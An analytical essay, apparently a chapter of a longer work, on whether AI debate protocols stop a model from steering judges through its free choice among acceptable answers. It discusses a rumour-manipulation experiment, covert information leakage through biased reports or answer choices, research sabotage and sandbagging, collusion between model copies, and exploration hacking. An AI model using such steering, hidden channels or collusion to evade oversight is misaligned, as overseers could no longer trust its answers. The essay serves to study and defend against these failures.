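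The victim is another language model, told to act as a neutral analyst. It reads the posts and states its own conclusion. The experimenters then ask it whether the rumour is true.

One false rumour was that a police officer was the first person to die in the *Charlie Hebdo* attack. The attackers had first killed journalists inside the building. The posts described the officer's patrol nearby and called him the first to confront the attackers. None said he died first, but a victim model concluded that he had, with a confidence of 0.92.

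Hu and colleagues tested 14 models from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with five victims for each rumour. On average, the proprietary models accepted the rumour 74.4% of the time and the open-weight models 70.6%. When the victims passed their reports to a judge, either a majority vote or another language model that could also see the posts, the judge accepted the rumour more than 60% of the time.

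They conclude that stronger reasoning makes models more vulnerable, but their results are mixed. Asking two models to reason step by step raised the acceptance rate by 3.1 and 4.7 percentage points, and the larger Qwen models were easier to fool. But the rate fell from 85.5% for the smallest of the three GPT-4.1 models to 65.9% for the largest. It also fell with each newer Claude Haiku model, from 91.5% to 76.7% to 42.4%.

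Hu and colleagues don't report how often the models accepted the rumours before seeing any posts, so it is unclear how far the posts changed the models' beliefs. The closest baseline is a simpler attack on one victim model, in which a single model did all the attackers' work. With the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, it succeeded on 26.8% of attempts, compared with 77.0% for the full team. The arrangement of the evidence therefore seems to matter a lot. Leaving out only the Editor reduced the full team's rate to 69.7%, and leaving out the Director's criticism reduced it to 63.5%.

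The posts were also probably not all true. The Director, a language model, was responsible for checking them. In one published example, the rumour is that a café in Sydney held 13 hostages, and the attackers' material includes the statement that 13 people had been counted. If the rumour is false, that statement is false or nearly so. Some of the targets were also unverified rumours, so a model that accepted one was not necessarily wrong.

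The experiment has further limits as evidence about models trained by debate. The attackers were following instructions to promote a rumour, so the experiment doesn't show that any model would develop such an aim in training. The Director criticised the other attackers to make them more persuasive, but nobody argued the other side in front of the victims. All the victims were language models, and none was among the most capable models of late 2026.

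The experiment also ends in a wrong answer, which debate is meant to prevent. If the question were whether the officer died first, an opponent could point to the journalists, and the theorems would apply to that claim. But if the judge checked only the individual posts, they could all pass. Holland and colleagues, who study what a debate can convey beyond its verdict, cite the experiment to show that models can manipulate beliefs without making directly false claims. The experiment doesn't test the laboratory's situation, in which the AI's final answer is also correct.

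## Choosing what to say inside a debate that ends in the right verdict

After a debater has settled on an answer, it still chooses which evidence to bring up and how to word it. Two defences of the same true claim can leave the judge with different beliefs about other things. Holland and colleagues, three researchers at the Australian science agency CSIRO, study this freedom in a purely mathematical preprint from September 2026.

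In one example, Alice has to show that a bridge is unsafe, which is true. She also wants the judge to learn that neglected maintenance caused the damage, though nobody has asked about the cause. She can win the debate fairly by proving the bridge is unsafe with evidence that also hints at poor maintenance.

### Two objectives for one debater

Holland and colleagues give the debater a task objective $\Phi$, which measures what the protocol is meant to reward, and a latent objective $\Psi$, which measures some other effect of the exchange. In a debate, the expected value of $\Phi$ is Alice's chance of winning. She chooses her strategy to maximise the expected value of

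$$\Phi + \lambda \Psi \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\Phi] \geq \gamma$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight she puts on the latent objective and $\gamma$ is the lowest acceptable win rate. Holland and colleagues call this "task-admissible latent optimisation". It extends the earlier point about equally rewarded answers to the messages inside a debate, and the threshold lets Alice give up a little reward as well. If honest play wins 67% of the time and $\gamma$ is 0.65, she may use any strategy that wins at least 65%.

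The latent objective they analyse is disclosure. Let $Q$ be a fact that Alice knows and that the debate is not about. Disclosure is the mutual information between $Q$ and everything the judge sees:

$$\Psi = H(Q \mid x) - H(Q \mid x, \text{judge's view})$$

$H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about $Q$ in bits. If $Q$ is a yes-or-no fact with even odds, $\Psi$ ranges from 0, when the judge's view contains no information about $Q$, to 1, when a perfect reasoner could work out $Q$ for certain from that view.

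A better-informed judge is often welcome, so disclosure is more of a concern if the real audience is someone else, such as another AI that reads the transcript later. In a footnote, Holland and colleagues mention a more sinister objective, pushing the judge's beliefs towards a target that Alice has picked, but their theorems don't cover it.

### A debate about probabilities

Holland and colleagues apply the framework to the version of doubly-efficient debate for human judges whose answers vary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues presented this protocol at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024.

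Suppose that a procedure $M$ of $T$ steps would settle the question, and that some steps consult human judgement. People disagree, so such a step has only a probability of coming out as 1 ("yes"). Alice claims that the whole procedure ends in 1 with probability at least 2/3, and Bob disputes this. Each step of $M$ gets one round:

1. Alice reports $\hat{p}_t$, her estimate of the probability that this step comes out as 1, given the steps so far.
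2. Alice asks a separate copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a separate copy of Alice for another. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part, so neither debater can control the total alone.
3. The step comes out as 1 if the total is at most $\hat{p}_t$, and as 0 otherwise.
4. Bob may abort if he thinks that Alice's report is wrong.

If Bob aborts, the judge samples human answers to the disputed step many times and compares their average with $\hat{p}_t$. Alice loses if the two differ by at least $1/(4d)$, where $d$ is a number fixed in advance, and otherwise she wins. If Bob never aborts, the outcome of the last step is the verdict.

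Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of studies on caffeine and learning. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice leaves out one study and reports that a person would find such a flaw in it with probability 3/4. If Bob aborts, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find such a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

The tolerance depends on how sensitive $M$ is to small changes in human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call $M$ $K$-Lipschitz if changing the probabilities of the human answers by at most $\delta$ changes the probability that $M$ outputs 1 by less than $K\delta$. They set $d = \lceil 150K \rceil$. Every $T$-step procedure is $K$-Lipschitz for some $K$ proportional to $T$, but the protocol saves the judge work only if $K$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$.

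Take $K = 1$, which gives $d = 150$ and a tolerance of 1/600. To settle one dispute, the judge draws

$$192\, d^2 \ln 100 \ \approx\ 20 \text{ million}$$

samples. This is a "constant" number only in the sense that it doesn't grow with $T$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose the constants to make a proof work, and their computer-checked version of the theorem uses different ones. Still, precision on this scale is expensive under any analysis. An average of 360,000 answers to an evenly split question typically misses the true probability by about 1/1200.

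The judge can't set the tolerance to zero, because a sample average almost never equals the true probability exactly. Alice can use whatever room this leaves her. (Holland and colleagues quote a completeness of 2/3 for the protocol, but the original theorem proves 3/5.)

### A bias too small to lose by

An honest Alice simulates each step $R$ times, using what she knows about human judgement, and reports the average $\bar{p}_t$. The biased Alice of Holland and colleagues does the same and then adds a small amount whose sign depends on the hidden fact:

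$$\hat{p}_t = \bar{p}_t + \Delta Q, \qquad Q \in \{-1, +1\}$$

She clips the result to the range $[0, 1]$. Bob runs $R$ simulations of his own and aborts if his average differs from her report by at least $1/(2d)$.

Theorem 1 covers small biases. Let $\alpha^*$ be the true probability that $M$ ends in 1, and assume $K \geq 1$, $R \geq 192 d^2 \ln(100T)$ and $\Delta < 1/(16d)$. Against this Bob, Alice's chance of winning satisfies

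$$\left(\alpha^* - \tfrac{1}{100}\right) \cdot \tfrac{299}{300} \ \leq\ \Pr[\text{Alice wins}] \ \leq\ \alpha^* + \tfrac{1}{100} + \tfrac{1}{300}$$

With $K = 1$, the bias has to stay below 1/2400. If $\alpha^* = 2/3$, Alice wins between 65.4% and 68.0% of the time. The same bounds hold without any bias, so the bias lowers her chance of winning by at most 2.6 percentage points. The actual drop is probably far smaller, because when $K = 1$, shifting the human answers by 1/2400 shifts the final probability by less than 1/2400. In the caffeine review, she would report about 75.04% or 74.96% instead of her honest estimate of 75%.

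Bob has no good reply. Unless someone's sample is unusually bad, Alice's report is within 1/1200 of the truth, counting both her sampling error and her bias. Bob's own estimate is also within 1/1200 of the truth, so it differs from her report by less than 1/600, which is below his threshold of 1/300 for aborting. If he aborted anyway, the judge would also find a gap below 1/600, and Alice would win immediately.

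Large biases do fail. Theorem 2 shows that if every step's probability lies between 0.01 and 0.99, a bias well above 1/300 makes Bob abort almost immediately, and Alice then wins at most about 1% of the time.

It is doubtful whether the biased Alice counts as honest, since she believes 75% and reports 75.04%. A strategically honest speaker makes only claims that match its beliefs, and Alice's report matches hers only if everybody reads it as "75%, give or take a little". Holland and colleagues treat the biased report as a perturbation of the honest strategy, which is mathematically reasonable. But the theorem is more about tolerance than honesty. If a protocol can't punish errors below a certain size, a debater can deliberately choose which of those errors to make.

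### How quickly the bias adds up

Theorem 3 gives a lower bound on disclosure. It assumes that every step's probability lies between 0.01 and 0.99, that $Q$ is uncertain enough beforehand, and that Bob is honest. With a suitable number of simulations $R$, of order at most $d^2 \log T$, Alice's disclosure is at least a constant times

$$h_x \cdot \min\{1,\ \Delta^2 T\}$$

where $h_x$ is the initial entropy of $Q$.

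With $K = 1$ and a bias of 1/2400, $\Delta^2 T$ is only 0.00017 after 1,000 rounds and reaches 1 after $2400^2$, or 5.76 million, rounds. This arithmetic ignores the constant.

The square appears for the same reason that a slightly bent coin is hard to detect. Suppose every step is a fair coin toss, and Alice's bias moves the probability of a one to $1/2 \pm 1/2400$. Over 5.76 million rounds, the expected number of ones is 2.88 million plus or minus 2,400, and the standard deviation is 1,200. Guessing $Q$ from whether the count is above or below 2.88 million will be right about 98% of the time. Over 1,000 rounds, the bias moves the expected count by less than half a one, while the standard deviation is about 16, so the guess is little better than a coin toss.

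This reader also has to know what the count would have been without the bias. A human judge who can't tell whether 50.00% or 50.04% of people would agree with a step learns nothing from the difference. Mutual information measures what an ideal reader could extract, so it may greatly overstate what a person would notice.

The appendix gives the missing constants. If $Q$ has even odds, setting the proof's parameter $\beta$ to 0.1 guarantees 0.27 bits after about 12 million rounds, and further rounds don't increase that guarantee. No value of $\beta$ guarantees more than half of the initial entropy.

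In their discussion, Holland and colleagues write that disclosure grows with $\Delta T$, but this looks like a mistake. The theorem and its proof both have $\Delta^2 T$, and the caption of their graph describes quadratic growth in the bias. The difference is large, because $\Delta T$ would reach 1 after only 2,400 rounds.

The leak requires 5.76 million rounds, and only steps with an uncertain outcome count towards that total. A literature review might contain a thousand such steps, and at that length the leak is negligible. But the protocol has no practical advantage at that length either. Settling one dispute takes about 20 million human judgements, so for a procedure of fewer than 20 million steps, asking people about every step would take fewer judgements. With these constants, any debate long enough to save human effort is more than three times as long as the leak requires.

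The ratio stays the same for larger $K$ because both numbers grow with $d^2$. Distinguishing two probabilities about $1/d$ apart takes on the order of $d^2$ samples. The judge has to collect these samples when Bob disputes a step, while a reader of the transcript gets one per round without having to collect any.

$Q$ can also leak much faster if Bob disputes a report, because the judge then sees the reported number, which can reveal $Q$ completely. Suppose Alice runs only ten simulations, so her honest averages are multiples of 0.1, and she adds 0.03 when $Q = +1$ and subtracts 0.03 when $Q = -1$. A report of 0.73 then means $Q = +1$, and 0.77 means $Q = -1$. Holland and colleagues prove that this works whenever $2R\Delta$ is not a whole number.

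In Holland and colleagues' model, the judge sees only disputed reports, and Bob rarely disputes a small bias. But a laboratory that stored every report for later audits would open this channel in every round. Rounding to one decimal place would erase the code in the example. Holland and colleagues suggest changing the precision of reports, shortening debates and restricting access to transcripts, but they don't analyse any of these measures.

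### Checking a run of reports

Holland and colleagues argue that rewarding Alice for accurate reports won't always remove the bias, because her gain from the latent objective may exceed the extra reward.

They propose to let Bob challenge the last $W$ rounds together. Honest sampling errors fall on both sides of the truth and mostly cancel, while a constant bias accumulates. If he does, the judge samples all $W$ steps afresh, adds up the differences from Alice's reports, and rules against her if the total is at least $\sqrt{W}/(4d)$ in either direction.

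Theorem 4 keeps the condition on $R$ from Theorem 1 and lets Bob use both kinds of challenge. On a true claim, an honest Alice still wins with probability at least 3/5. An Alice with a constant bias of

$$\Delta \ \geq\ \frac{1}{d\sqrt{W}}$$

wins with probability at most 1/150.

For $K = 1$, catching a bias of 1/2400 requires $150\sqrt{W} \geq 2400$, which gives $W = 16^2 = 256$ rounds. Over this window, the bias adds up to about 0.107, four times the judge's threshold of 0.027.

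A window of 256 rounds catches only biases at the top of the range in Theorem 1, and catching a bias half as large takes four times as many rounds. Longer windows work well against this strategy. In a debate of 5.76 million rounds, a window of 25,600 catches any constant bias down to 1/24,000, and below that $\Delta^2 T$ is less than 0.01. But longer windows take more of the judge's time, and even for 256 rounds the protocol requires about 11 billion samples of human judgement per challenge.

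The bigger weakness is that Alice can change her strategy. Suppose that when $Q = +1$ she adds the bias in odd rounds and subtracts it in even rounds, and does the reverse when $Q = -1$. Her biases now cancel over any window of even length, but a reader who knows the pattern can learn about as much from each round as before. Bob could test for alternation too, but there are $2^{256}$ patterns of plus and minus in 256 rounds, and Alice can agree on one with her reader in advance.

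Holland and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee limits only the strategy they study and doesn't make the transcript confidential. The preprint also shows signs of being an early draft. Its introduction describes a remedy that gives less weight to debaters who drift from human judgement, but the protocol contains no weights.

### A correct answer that gives away a hidden fact

The search for a marked entry in a long list illustrates the paper's point more clearly, because nobody in it reports a number they don't believe. The list has $N$ entries, of which $4m$ are marked, and its two halves are branch 0 and branch 1. One branch holds $3m$ of the marked entries and the other holds $m$. The hidden fact $Q$, now 0 or 1, is which branch holds $3m$.

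If the program favours neither branch, its answer, which is always correct, falls in branch 1 with probability 1/4 if $Q = 0$ and 3/4 if $Q = 1$. If both cases are equally likely, the branch of the answer therefore reveals

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\log_2 4 + \tfrac{3}{4}\log_2 \tfrac{4}{3}\right) \approx 0.19 \text{ bits}$$

about $Q$. The time the search takes reveals nothing, since it needs $N/(4m)$ looks on average in both cases.

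This program has no latent objective. It chooses uniformly at random among the correct answers, which would stop a program from adding a message of its own, but its answer still leaks 0.19 bits about the list. So disclosure alone isn't evidence that a system has an objective to disclose anything.

A program with access to $Q$ can reveal more. Suppose it looks in branch 1 with probability 0.9 when $Q = 1$ and with probability 0.1 when $Q = 0$. Its answer then falls in the branch that matches $Q$ in 27 cases out of 28, which reveals 0.78 bits. If it looks only in the matching branch, it reveals the full bit and finishes sooner, after $N/(6m)$ looks on average, because that branch holds most of the marks. A reward for speed would therefore encourage revealing $Q$.

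The program could just as well use the two branches to signal a fact unrelated to the list. Both branches contain marked entries, so it can always return a correct position from either one. When the signal requires the sparser branch, the search takes $N/(2m)$ looks on average, twice as long as the ordinary search.

One free choice between correct answers can thus carry a full bit, while the biased probabilities need millions of rounds to convey about as much. The slow rate in Theorem 3 applies to one narrow channel, and a debate in ordinary language has many others. In the caffeine review, Alice is supposed to quote text from each study to explain why she included it. If two passages justify the decision equally well, her choice between them can carry one bit per study without any misquotation.

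## Whether debating which answer is best closes the gap

In most of the debates described so far, the judge decides whether one answer is correct. A debate can instead ask the judge which of two answers is better. The judge then also checks the model's choice of answer, and an opponent can win by naming a drawback that nobody thought to ask about. This is a strong objection to the argument that the choice stays free, and it succeeds for many ordinary drawbacks.

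### Alaska against Bali

The vacation example from Irving and colleagues is a debate about which answer is best. They ask "Where should I go on vacation?", and an OpenAI blog post about debate words the question as "What's the best place to go on vacation?" Many destinations would be acceptable answers to the first question, but the judge hears arguments for both Alaska and Bali and has to prefer one.

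Let $J(y)$ be the judge's rating of the answer $y$ after hearing the arguments. If the judge can rank every pair of destinations, two statements are enough to find the best one. Alice names a destination $a$, Bob names a destination $b$, and Bob has no winning reply exactly when

$$J(a) \geq J(b) \quad \text{for every } b$$

Alice therefore has to open with the best destination, and she can't correct herself later. In one variant, Alice says "Alaska", Bob replies "Bali", and Alice answers "Wait, no...Hawaii!" Irving and colleagues give the win to Bob because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

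In further statements, the debaters raise drawbacks that the judge would have missed. For example, the traveller never asked about passports, but Alice mentions the passport because it helps her win.

The same could happen in the laboratory if Alice proposes one of the two plans that delay the discovery of the AI's flaw. Bob can propose one of the other 14 and point out that Alice's plan ties up the only instrument that might reveal the flaw. The laboratory would surely prefer Bob's plan, even if it hadn't known about the flaw beforehand. Similarly, a rival financial adviser would mention that the recommended fund belongs to the first adviser's brother.

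Bob can deter Alice from proposing a delaying plan even if he doesn't reliably expose such plans. Suppose the judge tosses a coin between equally good plans, so Alice wins half her debates with a harmless plan. If Bob exposes a delaying plan with probability $r$, Alice wins with probability $(1-r)/2$ when she proposes one, which lowers her chance of winning by $r/2$. With $r = 0.1$, this deters any AI whose latent objective has a weight $\lambda$ below 0.05. When the judge only checked whether the plan was sound, any $\lambda$ above zero was enough for steering.

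The condition that the judge can rank pairs is not trivial. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of several judges as a remedy for biased judgement, but majorities can go round in circles. Suppose three judges rank the destinations as follows:

- Alaska, Bali, Chile
- Bali, Chile, Alaska
- Chile, Alaska, Bali

Two of the three prefer Alaska to Bali, two prefer Bali to Chile, and two prefer Chile to Alaska. Whoever answers second can then always win, so no opening answer is best.

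Bob also has to find the better answer. This is easy for a holiday, but the best answer either debater can find for a large program may be far from the best possible one.

### Advice that leaves out a known problem

In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving use research sabotage to illustrate their problem. Researchers ask an AI for open-ended advice on which experiments to prioritise. A deceptive AI gives sound advice but systematically omits things the researchers have overlooked.

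Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that this is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. If only one of two pieces of advice pointed out the oversight, a judge comparing them would prefer that one, provided the judge could recognise the problem. Developers can always build such comparisons into the reward, so the AI would receive less reward for not mentioning the oversight.

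According to a footnote in the post, sandbagging usually means underperforming on a well-defined reward, but the AI in the example still earns a high reward. The disagreement is partly about which reward the developer uses. If the reward includes pairwise comparisons, Greenblatt seems right about this example.

He thinks the main danger is an answer that does well on everything people can check but also pursues a side objective very subtly, for instance by adding a security vulnerability or persuading the reader about something unrelated. If a person would recognise the problem once it was pointed out, debate can still reward an opponent for pointing it out. The remaining worry in that case is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a behaviour that training would reward. If Bob never names the vulnerability, he never gets a reward for naming it, so training can't teach him to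 do it.

Pfau replied that research sabotage can differ from ordinary sandbagging in two situations. In one, a model may easily come up with a harmful answer, but an argument that would let a person recognise the harm is much harder to produce. For example, a program's weakness might come from the interaction of hundreds of lines, none of which looks wrong.

The prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues helps with some of these cases, because Bob doesn't have to point to the faulty line. But people still have to judge the last sub-claims. If they couldn't recognise the harm even after the best possible explanation, which Greenblatt accepts may happen, changing the debate format won't help.

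Pfau's other situation is harm that builds up over many answers. Suppose any of four instruments could reveal the AI's flaw, and four separate plans each book a different one for the same month. A judge who looks at only one plan sees that the other three instruments are free. Only the four plans together keep the flaw hidden. In Pfau's example, this could go unnoticed because the reviewing model has no access to the earlier actions or has too many to look through.

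Irving and colleagues treat each debate as an independent game. Letting Bob cite the bookings made by earlier plans would solve the problem with the instruments, since he could show the judge one calendar. Finding four connected choices among thousands of answers about unrelated projects would be much harder.

Greenblatt replied that he had claimed only that the example in the post was sandbagging, not that all research sabotage is. The two largely agree that comparison works when the harm lies within one answer, a person can recognise it, and an opponent is willing to point it out.

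### When competing parties reveal everything

Economists have studied when interested parties volunteer what they know. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analyses a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and earns more commission the more he sells. He may withhold data or describe it vaguely, but he can't misreport it. Milgrom proves that if the buyer can detect any withholding, the salesman discloses everything relevant in every equilibrium where the buyer takes his reports seriously.

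Suppose, for example, that a product's quality is 1, 2, 3 or 4, with equal probability. If the buyer learned nothing from silence, she would assume the average, 2.5. A salesman whose product has quality 3 or 4 would then do better by disclosing it. Once the buyer knows this, she takes silence to mean a quality of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5, so a salesman with quality 2 discloses it too. Only a salesman with quality 1 has no reason to disclose, so the buyer correctly infers from silence that the quality is 1.

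For this to work, the buyer has to know there is something the salesman could have told her, and she needs time to listen. In another version of the model, she can take in only $k$ of his $N$ facts, and Milgrom finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the $k$ most favourable. A sceptical buyer discounts what she hears accordingly, but she never learns the other facts.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) ask whether competition between interested parties brings out all the information relevant to a decision. Competition may be unnecessary when the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences, but it isn't generally sufficient when she is unsophisticated or poorly informed. However, if the parties' interests are opposed enough, competition can reduce or even eliminate her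 need for prior knowledge and sophistication.

This is the best theoretical support for comparative debate. The laboratory doesn't know to ask about a flaw, but it may not have to if the debaters are properly opposed.

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises Milgrom and Roberts's result that full disclosure is the only equilibrium if, for every possible state of the world, some party wants that state to be known. The paper also describes a market in which competition leads firms to hide information. Two firms each sell a drug that works well for any given consumer with probability 0.2. Half the consumers buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy the better one only if its chance of working exceeds 0.5. Each firm can reveal for whom its own drug works, or reveal nothing. The table gives the share of consumers who buy from each firm.

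| | Firm 2 reveals nothing | Firm 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 reveals nothing | 25% and 25% | 40% and 20% |
| Firm 1 reveals | 20% and 40% | 34% and 34% |

Each firm sells more by revealing nothing, whatever the other firm does. Consumers therefore learn nothing, although both firms would sell more if both revealed. If each firm can also publish the facts about its rival's drug, each wants to do so, and full disclosure becomes an equilibrium.

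Debate has this feature because Bob can attack Alice's answer as well as recommend his own. If each model only presented its own plan, the contest would be more like the market in the table, and a debater with a delaying plan could avoid mentioning the delay.

### Two copies of one model

Irving and colleagues suggest giving both debaters the same weights so that they are equally strong, but this makes it less certain that their interests are opposed. Although their rewards are still opposed, the laboratory's flaw is in the model that both debaters are copies of, so both may tend to hide it.

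Suppose each debater earns 1 for a win and 1/2 for an even debate, and values a delaying plan at a further $\lambda$ if the laboratory adopts it. Alice proposes one delaying plan. If Bob proposes the other and says nothing about the delay, each gets $1/2 + \lambda$. If he exposes the delay and offers a harmless plan, he wins and gets 1. He therefore keeps quiet only if $\lambda > 1/2$, meaning that he values the delaying plan at more than half a win. This makes collusion hard in a single debate.

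It becomes easier if the debaters care about later debates. Irving and colleagues argue that memory of past debates doesn't change optimal play, because the game is zero-sum. With a shared latent objective the two payoffs add up to $1 + 2\lambda$ when the debaters collude and to 1 when they don't, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Let each debater value every debate at $\delta$ times the one before it, and suppose that after a single exposure both propose harmless plans forever. Keeping quiet then pays if

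$$\frac{1/2 + \lambda}{1 - \delta} \ \geq\ 1 + \frac{\delta/2}{1 - \delta}, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad \lambda \ \geq\ \frac{1 - \delta}{2}$$

With $\delta = 0.99$, a preference of 0.005 is enough.

This calculation assumes that the models plan across debates, and it isn't clear that training would produce such models. Training reinforces whatever wins, so if Bob occasionally exposes a delay, he gets more reward each time and should learn to do it more often, even if he started with a mild preference for silence.

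Exploration hacking would prevent this learning. If Bob exposes a delaying plan only once in a million debates on average, 100,000 training debates have about a 10% chance of containing even one exposure. Pfau and Irving mention a similar risk for a game they propose, in which two players with the same misaligned goals might collude to avoid exploring.

Comparison can also fail without collusion. Suppose the same model plays both debaters, who answer independently, and each proposes a delaying plan with probability $p$. They propose one delaying and one harmless plan with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 22% for $p = 1/8$ but 2% for $p = 0.99$. When both plans cause the same delay, mentioning it hurts both debaters equally, so neither has a reason to mention it. Training therefore has fewer chances to correct the habit when it is strong. Having Bob answer second and rewarding him for finding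 a better plan would help.

Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that if each party can reveal as much alone as all of them could together, competition never leads to less information than collusion would. But two copies with a shared objective might reveal nothing about the delay if they colluded, in which case the theorem sets no useful minimum. The theorem also assumes that the parties move at the same time. Debaters usually speak in turn, and Gentzkow and Kamenica note that each party may then stay quiet for fear of what the others would reveal in reply.

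A developer could use a different model as Bob, one with no stake in hiding Alice's flaw. But that model might be weaker and miss the delay. Irving and colleagues warn that if Alice is too strong, she may be able to lie in ways that Bob can't refute.

The facts must also be verifiable. Milgrom's salesman can't misreport, but Bob can falsely accuse a harmless plan of causing a delay. Greenblatt likewise says that pointing out real issues has to work better than pointing out fake ones. Suppose Bob makes the accusation in every debate, and the judge believes it with probability $t$ when true and $f$ when false. If Alice loses whenever the judge believes him, choosing a delaying plan over a harmless one raises her chance of losing by $t - f$. With $t = 0.6$ and $f = 0.5$, the increase is only 0.1.

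Part of the accusation is easy to verify, because the plan states which instruments it needs and for how long. It is harder to show that the AI has a flaw and that somebody would otherwise have found it. Bob could demonstrate the flaw if he knew an input that triggers it. Irving and colleagues suggest giving each debater access to the other's activations (the internal numbers a network computes as it works), which they think would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". Bob might then see that Alice chose her plan for the delay, but he would still have to persuade the judge.

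A sceptical judge could compensate for debaters whose interests aren't opposed, but the laboratory is badly placed to be one. Milgrom's buyer treats the salesman's silence as a bad sign because she knows what he has left out. A judge who has never thought of a hidden flaw won't notice its absence when two debaters discuss only cost and design. Penalising every omission isn't practical either, because a debate that follows a single line of argument leaves out most considerations by design.

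Comparative debate therefore relies mostly on the debaters having opposed interests, which is the condition that copies of one model are most likely to violate. When the debaters are trained separately or their shared preferences are weak, it probably catches many harmful choices that a correctness check would miss.

### What a comparison leaves free

When comparison works, it replaces the acceptable set with a smaller one. Let $\tau$ be the judge's tolerance, the largest difference in rating that doesn't affect the verdict. The answers that survive are

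$$T(x) = \big\{\, y \in S(x) \,:\, J(y) \geq \max_{y'} J(y') - \tau \,\big\}$$

The argument about free choice applies to $T(x)$ just as it did to $S(x)$.

Some of the surviving answers are exactly tied, such as two programs that differ only in their variable names. They stay tied even if both debaters are honest and say everything they know, unless one debater can show that the names encode a message.

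Other answers survive because the differences in rating are small. Suppose the best plan is rated 0.90 and the tolerance is 0.02. If the judge deducts 0.01 for a one-week delay, a plan that is otherwise as good survives even after Bob points out the delay. A hundred such choices could add up to a delay of nearly two years. Real judges have no sharp cut-off, but if they pick the better of two close plans only 51% of the time, a debater who chooses the worse one loses just 0.01 in reward. The win-rate threshold of Holland and colleagues allows for this kind of trade.

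Narrow comparisons are also hard to defend in the newer protocols, which require arguments that don't depend on a few delicate sub-claims. For example, Alice might claim that her plan beats another on more than half of 20 equally weighted criteria. If it wins on 18, the claim fails only if she is wrong about at least eight of them, and the fractional block sensitivity is $18/8 = 2.25$. If it wins on 11, one mistake is enough, and the sensitivity is 11. An honest Alice may be unable to defend such a narrow lead. She can defend the weaker claim that her plan is about as good as any other, but then several plans meet the standard again.

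A judge may also refuse to weigh one criterion against another. Irving and colleagues let a debater argue that Bali and Alaska are "too dissimilar to compare". If the judge accepts the same argument about cost, speed and scientific value, Bob can defeat a plan only with one that is better on all three. If 16 plans are ranked randomly and independently on each criterion, an average of 3.4 are unbeatable with two criteria and 6.5 with three.

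Finally, the judge's ratings may leave out the side effect, perhaps because both debaters prefer not to mention the delay or because neither can prove it. The comparison then covers only cost and design, so whether a delaying plan survives is a matter of luck.

Suppose four of the 16 plans survive and the ratings have nothing to do with the delay. There are 1,820 possible sets of four:

| Delaying plans among the four | Number of sets | Probability |
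|---|---|---|
| None | 1,001 | 55% |
| One | 728 | 40% |
| Two | 91 | 5% |

A steering AI succeeds if at least one of the four plans is a delaying plan, which happens 45% of the time. This is the same success rate as for an AI that can defend only four plans. A random pick still has a 12.5% chance of being a delaying plan.

The comparison cuts the steering AI's success rate from 100% to 45%, which is still 3.6 times the rate of a random pick. A judge who always narrowed the field to a single plan would remove the steering AI's advantage, but one accepted plan in eight would still delay the discovery. To get below that rate, the judge must care about the delay, and the opponent must be willing and able to point it out.

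## What it would take to constrain the choice: unique answers and random answers

Even a well-judged comparison leaves a steering AI some freedom among the answers that survive it. To remove that freedom, a theorem would have to bound the selection rule $q$ as well as the error rate. For any latent objective $s$ in some broad class, it would have to guarantee something like this at equilibrium:

$$\sum_{y \in S(x)} q(y \mid x)\, s(x, y) \ \leq\ b(x) + \delta$$

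where $b(x)$ is the average of $s$ over the acceptable set and $\delta$ is small. For the laboratory's 16 sound plans, $b(x) = 1/8$, so the AI could propose one of the two delaying plans only slightly more often than a random pick would.

A protocol could achieve this by making the model choose at random. It could also admit only one answer, determined by a rule unrelated to $s$. That answer might still be a delaying plan, but the AI's preference would not influence it.

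### Proofs that allow one answer

In a pseudo-deterministic proof, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced, the verifier ends with the same answer whatever the prover does. For every question $x$ that has an acceptable answer, there is one canonical answer $c(x)$ in $S(x)$ such that

$$\begin{aligned} \text{for some prover } P: \quad & \Pr[V \text{ outputs } c(x)] \ \geq\ \tfrac{2}{3} \\ \text{for every prover } P': \quad & \Pr[V \text{ outputs } c(x) \text{ or rejects}] \ \geq\ \tfrac{2}{3} \end{aligned}$$

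Repetition brings both probabilities close to 1. The second line, which the debate theorems lack, means that a dishonest prover can only help the verifier reach $c(x)$ or make it reject.

The main example is graph isomorphism. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and an isomorphism matches the points of one graph to those of another so that the lines match too. Two squares have eight isomorphisms between them, because a square has eight symmetries (four rotations, each with or without a flip).

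The prover sends any one isomorphism and the symmetries of the first graph. The verifier uses these to compute the isomorphism that comes first in alphabetical order, and outputs it. Any of the eight isomorphisms would lead to the same output, so the prover's choice has no effect.

The prover could still cheat by leaving out symmetries. If it reported only the four rotations, the verifier would know of only four isomorphisms and might output the wrong one. To prevent this, the verifier requires the prover to show that certain pairs of graphs are not isomorphic. The verifier secretly picks one graph from a pair, randomly relabels its points, and asks which graph it picked. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are isomorphic, it can only guess, and its chance of answering 20 such questions correctly is about one in a million. The verifier can test all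 the pairs at once, so the number of rounds stays constant.

NP-complete search problems, such as finding a large clique, are the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and they probably don't have pseudo-deterministic proofs with a constant number of rounds. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if any of them had such a proof, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. The hierarchy is a sequence of apparently harder and harder classes of problems, and most complexity theorists expect all its levels to be different.

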